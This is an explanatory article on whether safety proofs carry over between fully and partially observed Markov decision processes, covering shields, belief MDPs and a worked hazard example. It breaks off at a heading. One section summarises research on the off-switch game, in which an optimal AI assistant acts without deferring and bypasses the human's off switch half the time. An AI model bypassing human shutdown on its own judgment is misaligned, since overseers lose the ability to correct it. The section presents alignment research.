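# Safety guarantees between fully and partially observed Markov decision processes

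## Markov decision processes, hidden states and what counts as safe

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from one state to the next, partly by chance and partly according to the action a controller picks at each step. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Control engineers, roboticists and researchers in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off) use it. It assumes that the controller always sees the true state, which isn't the case for a robot with a noisy estimate of its position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965, drops this assumption. The system behaves as before, but the controller receives only observations, and several states may produce the same one.

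Safety is much easier to prove in an MDP than in a POMDP. Some of the most basic verification problems for POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*). This makes it tempting to prove safety with the state fully observed, which raises the questions of whether the proof still holds for a controller that works from sensor readings and what is lost in translating one model into the other. A related question is whether guarantees for the parts of a system add up to a guarantee for the whole, a property called compositionality. At the 2023 European Control Conference, Bujorianu, Caulfield, Pym and Wisniewski (2023, *From MDP to POMDP and Back*) posed these as a single question of compositionality.

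### The two models

An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, s_0)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states. Each state is a complete description of the system at one moment.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
- $P$ is the transition function: $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $s_0$ is the state in which the process starts.

Many definitions add rewards, but defining safety requires a set $U \subset S$ of unsafe states instead. Control theorists often let $S$ be continuous, such as the positions and speeds of a vehicle, but the finite version is enough to understand most of what follows.

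"Markov" means that, under $P$, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Seeing the state is such an advantage because it contains everything about the past that could matter for the future.

A POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, s_0, Z, O)$, where the first four elements are those of an MDP, $Z$ is a finite set of observations, and $O$ assigns an observation to every state. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic $O$, so the controller is uncertain about the current state only because different states can share an observation. If every state has its own observation ($Z = S$, with $O$ the identity), nothing is hidden and the POMDP is an ordinary MDP. Every MDP is therefore a POMDP, and the hard translation is from POMDPs to MDPs.

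A model with a deterministic observation function can still represent noisy sensors by putting the noise in the state. If a sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading, the modeller can make the latest reading part of the state, let $P$ produce the errors, and let $O$ report the reading while hiding the rest. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a proof that any POMDP with random or action-dependent observations has an equivalent, only polynomially larger, in which the observation is a deterministic function of the state.

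Their definition also requires that states with the same observation offer the same actions. Otherwise the controller could use its list of available actions to infer something about the state that the observation was supposed to hide.

### Policies may use only what the controller has seen

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. (Some authors write "strategy" or "scheduler" for the same thing.) In an MDP the rule may depend on the whole path so far, including every state along it. In a POMDP it may depend only on the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions

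$$h = z_0\, a_0\, z_1\, a_1 \dots a_{i-1}\, z_i .$$

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the restriction as a requirement that the policy treat two paths alike whenever their observations and actions all match, even if the underlying states differ. The restriction is needed because a controller has to be able to run the policy. The rule "turn right if the obstacle is on the left" works in an MDP, where the state is visible, but a controller that can't tell where the obstacle is can't follow it.

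The history matters in a POMDP because a single observation may reveal very little about the state. In an MDP, the best policy for reaching or avoiding a set of states, with no time limit, can depend on the current state alone. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show why this fails in a POMDP with the example of a robot in a grid of six cells, two of which look the same to it. The robot should get to a goal without passing through a hazardous cell. A policy with no memory has to choose the same move in both lookalike cells, and the probability of success is zero whether that move is always south or always east. A policy that remembers how often the robot has moved can go east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the second of the two cells, and then turn south.

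Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar robot on a twelve-cell grid that sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. One possible policy moves right three times without checking anything. This brings the robot to the intended cell with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and from there it can move back and forth between two safe cells for ever. A robot that saw its position would notice a failed move and repeat it until it worked. The grid and the odds are the same for both robots, so the first robot counts its moves blindly only because it cannot see its position.

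Policies can also choose actions at random, but this does not help them avoid unsafe states forever, even in a POMDP. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore consider only policies that pick a single action for each history.

Once a policy is in place, the system and its controller together form a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone, so an event such as "the robot enters the hazardous cell" has a probability. An MDP or POMDP has a safety probability only when combined with a policy and a horizon, the possibly infinite number of steps over which one counts violations.

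### A hazard on the left or on the right

A small example illustrates most of the subject. A hazard lies on the left or right of a passage, with probability ½ each, and does not move. The controller can go left, go right or look. It hits the hazard if it goes to the hazard's side and gets past if it goes to the other side. Each look identifies the hazard's side correctly with probability 0.9, and errors are independent across looks.

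A controller that sees the hazard goes to the other side and is safe with probability 1. One that never looks can only guess, so it is safe with probability 0.5. One that looks once and goes to the side opposite the reading is safe exactly when the reading is right, which happens with probability 0.9.

In a POMDP for this problem, six states record the side of the hazard and the latest reading (none, "left" or "right"). There is also a starting state, from which the process draws the side, a state for having got past the hazard, and a state for having hit it, which is the only unsafe state. If the hazard is on the left, a look sets the reading to "left" with probability 0.9 and to "right" with probability 0.1. The observation function returns only the reading. Changing it to return the side as well gives the MDP of the controller that sees everything.

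In the example, a controller that looks for ever never hits anything, so it meets the definition of safety but is useless. The task therefore also requires the controller to eventually go one way or the other. Whenever doing nothing is possible, it satisfies a pure safety requirement, which is why much of the literature pairs safety with a goal. Chakraborty and colleagues define a "reach-avoid" objective for this purpose, which requires the controller to reach a good state without meeting a bad state first.

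### Three strengths of safety

Everyone agrees that safety means staying out of $U$. People disagree, often without saying so, about how reliably and for how long.

The strictest requirement is that the system never enters $U$. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this requirement, counting a policy as safe only if the set of states reachable under it contains no unsafe state. Transitions in that work are deterministic, so the meaning of "reachable" is clear. When transitions are random, the requirement becomes that no possible run enters $U$, which in a finite model is the same as a safety probability of exactly 1. A run that enters $U$ does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so a single possible route into $U$, however unlikely, breaks the guarantee. In the hazard example,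 the controller that looks once and the one that guesses both fail this test.

A weaker demand allows some risk over a limited time:

$$\Pr(\text{the process enters } U \text{ within } H \text{ steps}) \le p .$$

*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for keeping the probability of reaching the unsafe set within $N$ steps below a chosen level.

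One can also require the same bound with no time limit, so that the probability of *ever* entering $U$ is at most $p$. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) addresses this case, and Chakraborty and colleagues look for policies under which the probability of avoiding all bad states forever exceeds a threshold. In the work on $k$-inductive certificates, however, $p$ is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, so it corresponds to $1 - p$ in the formula above, where $p$ is an upper bound on the probability of harm.

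A safety guarantee depends on its time limit. If a system has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, the probability of a failure is about 9.5% over 100 steps, about 63% over 1,000 steps, and 1 with no limit. A proof for $H = 100$ therefore does not show that a machine is safe to run for a year. In the hazard example, limited and unlimited guarantees are the same for a controller that looks once and goes, because nothing more can happen after that. Chakraborty and colleagues note that for POMDPs, whether some policy meets a safety threshold is decidable with a time limit but undecidable without one.

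Bujorianu and Wisniewski, who both contributed to the 2023 conference paper, work with a variant called p-safety. *Safety of stochastic systems* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) defines a process as p-safe if the probability that it hits the unsafe set before leaving its working state space is less than $p$. The definition sets no time limit. It ignores what happens after the process leaves the working space because, as *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2021) explains, the process has by then achieved its objective. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) phrase the same idea as visiting unsafe states before goal states. In the hazard example, leaving the working space means getting past the hazard, so an accident further down the road would not count.

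The group is slightly inconsistent about the boundary case. The abstract of *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* uses "less than" $p$, while the formal definition a few pages later uses "at most" $p$. The difference almost never matters, but the controller that looks once hits the hazard with probability exactly 0.1, so for $p = 0.1$ it meets the formal definition but not the one in the abstract.

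In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) extend p-safety from Markov chains to MDPs. Their policies assign to each *state* the probabilities with which the controller picks its actions, so the controller must know the state to follow one. They also assume that the process spends only finitely many steps outside the target and forbidden sets, which rules out a controller that keeps looking forever.

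### Some policy or every policy

"The system is safe" can mean that a safe policy exists, or that all policies are safe, and these are very different claims. Kwiatkowska and colleagues keep them apart by name. *Verification* asks whether a property holds under every policy. *Strategy synthesis* asks for one policy under which it holds. In terms of safety probabilities, verification concerns the worst policy and synthesis the best:

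$$\inf_{\sigma} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{never enter } U) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{\sigma} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{never enter } U),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the policies that the model allows.

Whether a safety guarantee should cover one policy or every policy depends on who makes the choices. An engineer who designs the controller needs only one good policy. If an adversary makes the choices, or a learning program that may try anything during training, a guarantee for one good policy is of little use because nothing forces them to follow it. *Safe Dynamic Programming* addresses a synthesis problem, searching over all policies for the one that minimises the probability of hitting the forbidden set.

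The hazard example shows how much the probability of staying safe can depend on the policy. When the hazard is visible, the best policy stays safe with probability 1, while the worst moves directly into the hazard and stays safe with probability 0. Most of the other policies are also very unsafe.

Both definitions also apply to a POMDP, except that $\sigma$ ranges only over policies that use observations. If the controller may look at most once, its best policy is to go to the side opposite the reading, which gives a safety probability of 0.9, compared with 1 under full observation. The minimum rises from 0 to 0.1, because a controller trying to hit the hazard must rely on the same unreliable reading and misses one time in ten.

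## Which guarantees survive when the controller cannot see the state

A controller that sees the true state can do everything that a controller with only sensor readings can do, and usually more. For most guarantees, this determines whether they carry over between an MDP and a POMDP.

A POMDP policy is an MDP policy that behaves the same way after histories the controller cannot tell apart. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) uses $\Sigma$ for the set of all policies of the MDP and $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$ for the set of those that use only observations, so $\Sigma_{\text{obs}} \subseteq \Sigma$.

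A policy in $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$ also has the same safety probability in both models. It picks the same action after any given path, and both models have the same transition function $P$, so the policy produces the same Markov chain in each. Hiding the state only changes which policies the controller can run.

The lowest value over a subset can't be below the lowest value over the whole set, and the highest can't be above the highest. Writing $\Pr^{\sigma}$ for the probability that the process never enters $U$ under policy $\sigma$, this gives

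$$\inf_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma} \;\le\; \inf_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{obs}}} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma} \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{obs}}} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma} \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma} .$$

The argument doesn't depend on the horizon, so it works for safety over $H$ steps, for safety without a time limit and for p-safety.

### Four directions, two of which work

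A guarantee can hold for every policy or for at least one policy, and we can ask whether it transfers from the MDP to the POMDP or from the POMDP to the MDP. This gives four cases, where $q$ is any required safety probability.

| Guarantee | Does it carry over? | Hazard example, at most one look |
|---|---|---|
| Every MDP policy is safe with probability at least $q$ | Yes, to every POMDP policy | Lowest value rises from 0 to 0.1 |
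| Some MDP policy is safe with probability at least $q$ | Not in general | Highest value falls from 1 to 0.9 |
| Some POMDP policy is safe with probability at least $q$ | Yes, to some MDP policy | Highest value rises from 0.9 to 1 |
| Every POMDP policy is safe with probability at least $q$ | Not in general | Lowest value falls from 0.1 to 0 |

**From every MDP policy to every POMDP policy.** The hazard example isn't a useful test of this case, because the worst MDP policy is safe with probability 0, which guarantees nothing for the POMDP. Suppose instead that a collision causes damage only one time in five. The worst policy for a controller that sees the hazard is to aim for it, which escapes damage with probability 0.8. A controller with one look should therefore escape damage with at least that probability under any policy. Its worst policy is to drive towards the reported side, which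 causes a collision with probability 0.9 and damage with probability 0.18, so it still escapes damage with probability 0.82.

This is a very convenient kind of guarantee. An engineer can prove it on the MDP, where verification is comparatively cheap, and it then covers whatever sensors the machine ends up with. The price is false alarms. A check over $\Sigma$ includes policies that no real controller could run, and it may fail only because of them. (Models of several components running together have a similar problem when they let one component's choices depend on another's private state.)

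**From some MDP policy to some POMDP policy.** This is the transfer that people most want, and it fails even in the hazard example.

Akshay, Genest and Vyas (2018), in *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with four states and no luck involved in the transitions. The process starts in $s_3$ or $s_4$ and should stay out of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Action $\alpha$ does nothing in $s_3$ but moves the process from $s_4$ to $s_1$. Action $\beta$ does nothing in $s_4$ but moves it from $s_3$ to $s_2$. A controller that sees the state plays $\alpha$ in $s_3$ and $\beta$ in $s_4$, and stays safe for ever. If both starting states are possible and the controller sees nothing, every choice puts some probability on $s_1$ or $s_2$, and choosing at random doesn't help. (Strictly, their requirement is that the probability distribution over states stay within a given region.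 In this example that comes to the same thing as never entering $s_1$ or $s_2$.)

The paper also shows that deciding whether a safe policy exists is much harder without observations. For MDPs, it takes polynomial time to decide whether some starting distribution in the region and some policy keep the distribution there forever. For controllers with no observations, the same question is undecidable when the region's boundaries may be partly open. The paper's example is a population of yeast cells, each of which responds to the substrate it sits on. A laboratory that could choose each cell's substrate according to the cell's state would be controlling an MDP, while one that has to put all the cells on the same substrate is in the position of a controller with no observations.

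The loss is sometimes small. If the robot may look three times and follow the majority of its readings, it is safe with probability 0.972, and with five looks the probability rises to about 0.991. It never reaches 1, because a robot that goes at all does so after finitely many looks, and any finite run of readings can be wrong. Enough looks can therefore preserve a guarantee of 0.99 in this example, but not a guarantee of certainty. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the controller should take one action in the first state and a different one in the next, but can't tell the two states apart. If it takes the first action $n$ times before switching, its expected reward is $1 - (1/2)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

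In other cases the loss is large. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* describes a model in which a policy that sees the state reaches its target with probability 1, while the best memoryless policy that uses observations reaches it with probability 37/64, or about 0.58. A policy with memory might recover some of the difference.

**From some POMDP policy to some MDP policy.** A controller that sees the state can run any POMDP policy by simulating the sensor readings and doing what the policy prescribes for them. If observations are a deterministic function of the state, the controller looks the reading up. If the sensor is noisy and the noise isn't part of the state, it samples a reading from the sensor's distribution.

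In the hazard example, a controller that sees the hazard on the left can roll a ten-sided die, write down "right" if it comes up 1 and "left" otherwise, and then go to the side opposite what it wrote. It is safe with probability 0.9, the same as the robot that looks once. The controller could simply avoid the hazard it sees, but this procedure proves that the MDP has a policy at least as good as the POMDP's best.

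The contrapositive is probably more useful in practice. If no MDP policy reaches the required safety probability, no POMDP policy does, and better sensors won't help. Algorithms for POMDPs rely on the same fact. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) computes the highest probability of reaching a target by narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound. The initial upper bound comes from assuming that the controller sees the full state after its first step. The initial lower bound comes from policies that ignore their observations. For the problem of getting past the hazard with one look, the upper bound is 1, the lower bound is 0.5, and the true value is 0.9.

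**From every POMDP policy to every MDP policy.** If the robot can't look at all, every policy that eventually goes is safe with probability exactly 0.5. This guarantee fails for a controller that sees the hazard, because it can hit the hazard every time. Even a modest improvement in the sensors is enough to break such a bound. With one look, the worst policy is safe with probability 0.1, and with three looks and a majority vote, that probability can fall to 0.028. A team that has verified an untrusted controller with a poor camera therefore has to verify it again after upgrading the camera.

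### Why a shield does not inherit the guarantee for every policy

A shield removes unsafe actions before the controller can take them. In the fully observed case, its designers compute a set $\nu(s)$ of permitted actions for each state $s$ and prove that every policy that picks only from $\nu(s)$ is safe. A guarantee over every MDP policy carries over to the POMDP, but this one covers only the policies that pick from $\nu(s)$. A shield proven on the MDP may therefore not protect a controller that can't see the state, because the controller may not know which actions $\nu(s)$ permits.

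The subset argument doesn't apply because the proof concerns every policy of a different MDP, one from which the designers have deleted the forbidden actions. This restricted MDP offers "go right" and "look" when the hazard is on the left, and "go left" and "look" when it is on the right. Before the robot looks, it can't tell these two states apart, so it doesn't know which action is forbidden. A POMDP must offer the same actions in states that look the same to the robot, so the restricted MDP can't be the underlying MDP of a POMDP with the robot's sensors.

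If the shield has its own perfect sensor, the guarantee holds, because the shield and controller together form a single MDP policy that never takes a forbidden action. But the controller can then work out where the hazard is from the actions the shield still allows, so the state is no longer really hidden.

If the shield has only the robot's readings, its designers must choose between two rules. The first treats the latest reading as true and permits only a move away from the reported side. Any policy that obeys the shield and moves after one reading is then safe with probability 0.9, rather than the probability of 1 proved for the MDP, and ten such passages in a row are all safe with probability of only about 0.35. The second rule permits a move only if it is safe in every state that might be the true one. Since any reading might be wrong, this rule always forbids both moves, and the robot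 can only keep looking.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) adopt the second rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They point out that a shield for a POMDP needs some form of state estimation, and they base theirs on a running record of which states are still possible. This record lets them prove that every policy that obeys the shield avoids the bad states. They also warn that a shield built only to avoid bad states may block every action. Adapting a state-based shield to error-prone perception is a further problem.

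### When the controller does not need to see

Some safe MDP policies do survive. The simplest case is the one where some action is safe in every state that looks the same. To make this precise, let $W$ be the set of states from which an MDP policy can avoid $U$ for ever with probability 1. For a state $s$ in $W$, let $\text{Safe}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to leave the process in $W$. Suppose that for every observation $z$ that some state in $W$ produces,

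$$\bigcap_{s \in W,\; O(s) = z} \text{Safe}(s) \;\neq\; \emptyset .$$

Then a controller that starts in $W$ can stay safe by always picking an action from this intersection. The action keeps the process in $W$ whichever of the lookalike states it is in, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The controller needs no memory or probabilities to do this.

The four-state example fails the test because $\alpha$ is the only safe action in $s_3$ and $\beta$ is the only one in $s_4$. The hazard example passes because looking is always safe. A vehicle also passes if it can stop safely anywhere, which it can't if it might be on a railway crossing. As before, staying safe may require the controller to do nothing useful, so adding a goal can undo the result. A model that fails the test may still have a safe policy, because a controller with memory can sometimes rule out one of the lookalike states.

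A similar argument applies to guarantees with probability below 1. If a best MDP policy chooses the same action in all states that look alike, it belongs to $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$, so the POMDP's best safety probability equals the MDP's. Whether this happens depends on the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), which covers the Storm verification tool, gives a POMDP whose result matches that of the fully observed version. After a change to the model, policies that use observations do worse than those that see the state, and verification takes much longer than for the MDP.

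### Hiding only what has nothing to do with safety

Safety guarantees also survive when the controller sees the part of the state that safety depends on and the hidden part affects only performance. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this condition. Its setting is harder than a POMDP because the agent also faces an adversary that sees everything. Safety means that the process has zero probability of entering a bad state, whatever the adversary does.

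They divide the state into a part $x^r$ that the agent can't fully see, a part $x^s$ that it can see, and a part $y$ that the adversary influences and the agent can also see. The method rests on these assumptions:

- The adversary's moves change only $y$.
- The agent's actions change only $x^r$ and $x^s$.
- The agent's rewards depend only on $x^r$ and $x^s$, and its uncertain observations depend only on $x^r$.
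- Whether a state is bad depends only on $x^s$ and $y$.

The last assumption matters most because it means that two states that differ only in their hidden part are either both bad or both acceptable. The method can therefore drop $x^r$ and treat safety as a fully observed game between agent and adversary. An optimisation program computes, for each state of that game, the set of actions that are safe against every adversary, and the method deletes all other actions from the original model. Every policy the agent can still follow is safe, so the agent is free to maximise its reward. Since the adversary can't affect the reward, this remaining problem is an ordinary POMDP with $y$ left out.

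The result is effectively a shield, and it avoids the problem described above because it depends only on what the agent can observe, so it blocks the same actions in states that look the same to the agent.

One case study is inspired by Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover. The helicopter must recharge every five steps, and the rover, acting as the adversary, chooses which of two charging points is active. The helicopter earns a reward for sampling good rocks and a penalty for sampling bad ones, and its sensor tells them apart correctly 80% of the time. Flying to one of the rocks and back to the charger takes six moves, three each way, which exceeds the limit by one. The method therefore removes the last move towards that rock. This restriction doesn't depend on whether the rock is good, so sensor errors don't affect it.

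Splitting the problem also saves a great deal of computing time. In a second case study, a delivery drone doesn't know its position but sees where it is relative to a balloon, which it must neither lose nor hit. On the largest grid, the safety game has 48 states and took 0.81 seconds to solve, while the POMDP for the reward has 663,229 states and took about seven hours. On a smaller grid, the split method took 51 minutes, while the method without the split didn't finish within the time limit of roughly 28 hours, even though the researchers had made the problem easier by replacing the adversary with one that moves at random.

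The researchers call their assumptions strong, and their definition of the safety game seems to need another that they don't list. The transition function allows the next value of the visible part $x^s$ to depend on the hidden part $x^r$. For example, if the helicopter's battery drained faster in a headwind that it couldn't detect, the next battery level would depend on the hidden wind, so the game would not be well defined on $x^s$ and $y$ alone. One could assume that the visible part evolves independently of the hidden part, or let the adversary choose the hidden part, which keeps the guarantee but forbids more actions.

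The method doesn't fit the hazard example, because safety there depends only on which side the hazard is on, and the robot can't see that. It would fit if the robot could see the hazard but didn't know, for example, which side of the passage led to the parcel it was looking for.

### An assistant with private information

A result in AI alignment fails similarly once information is no longer shared. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an AI assistant that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human and the assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what she wants. If she is rational, the assistant therefore loses nothing by waiting.

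*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows, and gives each of them a private observation. With a fully informed human, some optimal policy always defers to her, which resembles the existence of a safe policy in an MDP. Under partial observation, there may be no such policy. The policy-subset argument doesn't settle whether one exists, because the game has two informed parties, unlike an ordinary POMDP.

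Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

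| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, the average payoff is 2, so she lets the assistant go ahead. The overall expected payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the human still switches it off on version 1.0 and lets it go ahead on version 2.0. The payoffs are +3 and −1 for legacy code and 0 and +5 for modern code, an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though its payoffs are identical to the human's and she is perfectly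 rational.

The assistant acts alone because it knows the type of code and the human doesn't. Running legacy code is worthwhile on average, but she can't tell when the code is legacy. If the assistant could tell her, she would make the right choice in all four cases, the expected payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, then some optimal pair of policies has it always defer. This holds even if the human doesn't know the full state, as long as she knows everything the assistant does.

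Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. When both play optimally, better information never lowers the expected payoff, which here rises from 1 to 4/3. The assistant can also defer less when it has less information itself, or when a channel lets it tell the human a little more but not everything.

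The model covers a single round in which asking the human carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The assistant's behaviour is not harmful by the game's measure, since it earns the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues suggest that this behaviour becomes a concern when the payoff function leaves out some of what the human cares about, because the assistant would then be avoiding the off switch to pursue an incomplete goal.

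## Turning a POMDP into a fully observed process over beliefs

A safe policy for the underlying MDP may be useless to a controller that can't see the state. Another way to get an MDP from a POMDP is to use what the controller knows as the state. Nothing is hidden in the new process, so the controller can run any policy for it.

The controller knows the current state only through its *belief*, the probability of each state given the starting distribution and the history so far.

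### Updating a belief

Suppose the controller has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $z$. It computes its new belief in three steps:

1. **Predict.** Use the transition function to find how likely each next state is before the observation arrives: $\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')$.
2. **Weight.** Multiply the result for each $s'$ by $O(z \mid s')$, the probability that $s'$ produces the observation $z$. If observations are a deterministic function of the state, this factor is 1 or 0, so the step simply deletes the states that don't fit.
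3. **Normalise.** Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Together the steps are Bayes' rule:

$$b_{a,z}(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\,\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\Pr(z \mid b,a)} .$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all $s'$. It is also the probability of receiving $z$ after taking action $a$ with belief $b$.

The hazard in the example never moves, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The belief is a single number, the probability that the hazard is on the left, and it starts at 0.5. If the first look gives "left", the weights are $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ for left and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for right, and normalising gives 0.9. If the second look also gives "left", the weights are 0.81 and 0.01, and the belief rises to $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988. If the second look gives "right", both weights are 0.09 and the belief returns to 0.5.

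Each "left" reading multiplies the odds by nine, and each "right" reading divides them by nine. After $d$ more "left" readings than "right" ones, the belief is $9^d/(1+9^d)$, whatever the order of the readings. A robot that has had 500 readings of each kind therefore has the same belief about the side as one that has never looked.

These numbers depend on the model being accurate. If the sensor is right 80% of the time rather than 90%, the correct belief after two agreeing looks is about 0.941. If the sensor is right 90% of the time but the second look always repeats the first one's error, the correct belief is still 0.9. The robot would compute 0.988 in both cases.

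### Why the translation is exact for safety

The *belief MDP* has the POMDP's beliefs as its states. From belief $b$, action $a$ leads to $b_{a,z}$ with probability $\Pr(z \mid b,a)$. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that the belief can replace the history because, once the history is fixed, the rest of the run has the same distribution as a run that starts from the current belief.

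Safety needs one more step, because $U$ is a set of states and not a set of beliefs. A belief that puts probability 0.1 on an unsafe state is neither safe nor unsafe. The remedy is to merge all unsafe states into a single failure state $f$ that the process can never leave. The process has then entered $U$ within $H$ steps exactly when it is in $f$ at step $H$, so

$$\Pr(\text{the process enters } U \text{ within } H \text{ steps}) = \Pr(s_H = f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,b_H(f)\,] .$$

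The last equality holds because $b_H(f)$ is the probability of failure given the history, and averaging it over all histories gives the overall probability. We get the result for safety without a time limit by letting $H$ grow.

Suppose a robot looks twice and then goes to the side that seems safer. The two readings agree with probability 0.82, in which case the robot hits the hazard with probability $0.01/0.82$. They disagree with probability 0.18, in which case it hits the hazard with probability 0.5. Its overall probability of hitting the hazard is therefore $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1$, the same as after a single look.

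The equation holds for every policy, so the belief MDP has the same best and worst safety probabilities as the POMDP. Unlike a translation to the underlying MDP, this one is exact, but it turns a property of states into an expected value over beliefs.

Fijalkow and colleagues show how to avoid even that change. They give the merged state its own observation, so the controller can tell when the system has reached it, and prove that this doesn't alter the probability of reaching it. The observation comes only after the system has failed, which is too late to help. Until then, the controller may as well assume that the system hasn't failed, since its actions no longer matter if it has.

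### The best policy over a limited time

With a time limit, one can compute the highest safety probability by working backwards. Let $V_k(b)$ be the highest probability of not having failed after $k$ more steps, starting from belief $b$. Then

$$V_0(b) = 1 - b(f), \qquad V_{k+1}(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{z} \Pr(z \mid b,a)\; V_k(b_{a,z}) .$$

The answer for horizon $H$ is $V_H$ at the initial belief, and the best policy takes the maximising action at each step. This method is called dynamic programming.

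For the hazard, let $W_k(b)$ be the highest probability of getting past when the robot has at most $k$ looks left and must then go. With no looks left it goes to the likelier side, so $W_0(b) = \max(b, 1-b)$. With one look left, $W_1(b) = \max(b, 1-b, 0.9)$, which means that looking helps only if the belief is between 0.1 and 0.9. After one reading the belief is already 0.9 or 0.1, so a second look is worthless if it has to be the last. With three looks the value is

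$$W_3(0.5) = W_2(0.9) = 0.82 \times \tfrac{0.81}{0.82} + 0.18 \times 0.9 = 0.972 .$$

A majority vote over three readings gives the same result, but this robot stops after two if they agree, so it needs 2.18 readings on average.

Control theorists have a version of this method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities with discrete modes. In a heating system, for example, temperatures vary continuously while pumps and valves switch on and off. In *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Ding, Abate and Tomlin maximise the probability of staying in a safe set $W$ for $N$ steps. They leave the unsafe states as they are and add to the state a flag that starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 once the system has been outside $W$. The controller tracks a joint distribution over the flag and the current state, and the same backward calculation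 applies, with integrals in place of sums.

Their example shows why a belief about the current state alone is not enough. Four positions lie in a row, and only the middle two are safe. At each step the controller must move one position left or right, but stays in place if it moves into the wall at either end. A sensor reports which half of the row the controller is in and is right with probability $\alpha$. The process starts in one of the middle positions with probability $\beta$ and at one of the ends otherwise, with the two positions in each pair equally likely. The best safety probability is $\alpha\beta$ for every horizon of at least one step. Only the first move is uncertain, because a controller that started in the middle and is still safe after one move must be in the other middle position, and can move back and forth between the two from then on.

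Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first reading is "left", and the controller moves right. It is now four times as likely to have started at the unsafe left end and be in the second position as to have started in the second and be in the third. Another reading can't reverse those odds. If the controller used the ordinary belief, it would move right again, and the only runs that were still safe would end at the unsafe right end. With the flag, it ignores the runs that have already failed and moves left.

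Continuous states also mean that an optimal policy may not exist. Ding and colleagues guarantee only policies that come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information*, give conditions under which an optimal policy exists for expected costs and backward calculations converge to its value. One condition is that the distribution of observations changes continuously with the state in a strong sense. A sensor that perfectly reports one coordinate of the state violates this condition, so Feinberg and colleagues treat such systems separately.

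Even a finite POMDP takes a lot of computation to solve this way. A belief over $n$ states is a point in a continuous space of $n-1$ dimensions. Over a finite horizon, the function $V_k$ consists of flat pieces, such as the three pieces of $W_1$, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that there can be exponentially many. The finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

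### Without a time limit, the question is undecidable

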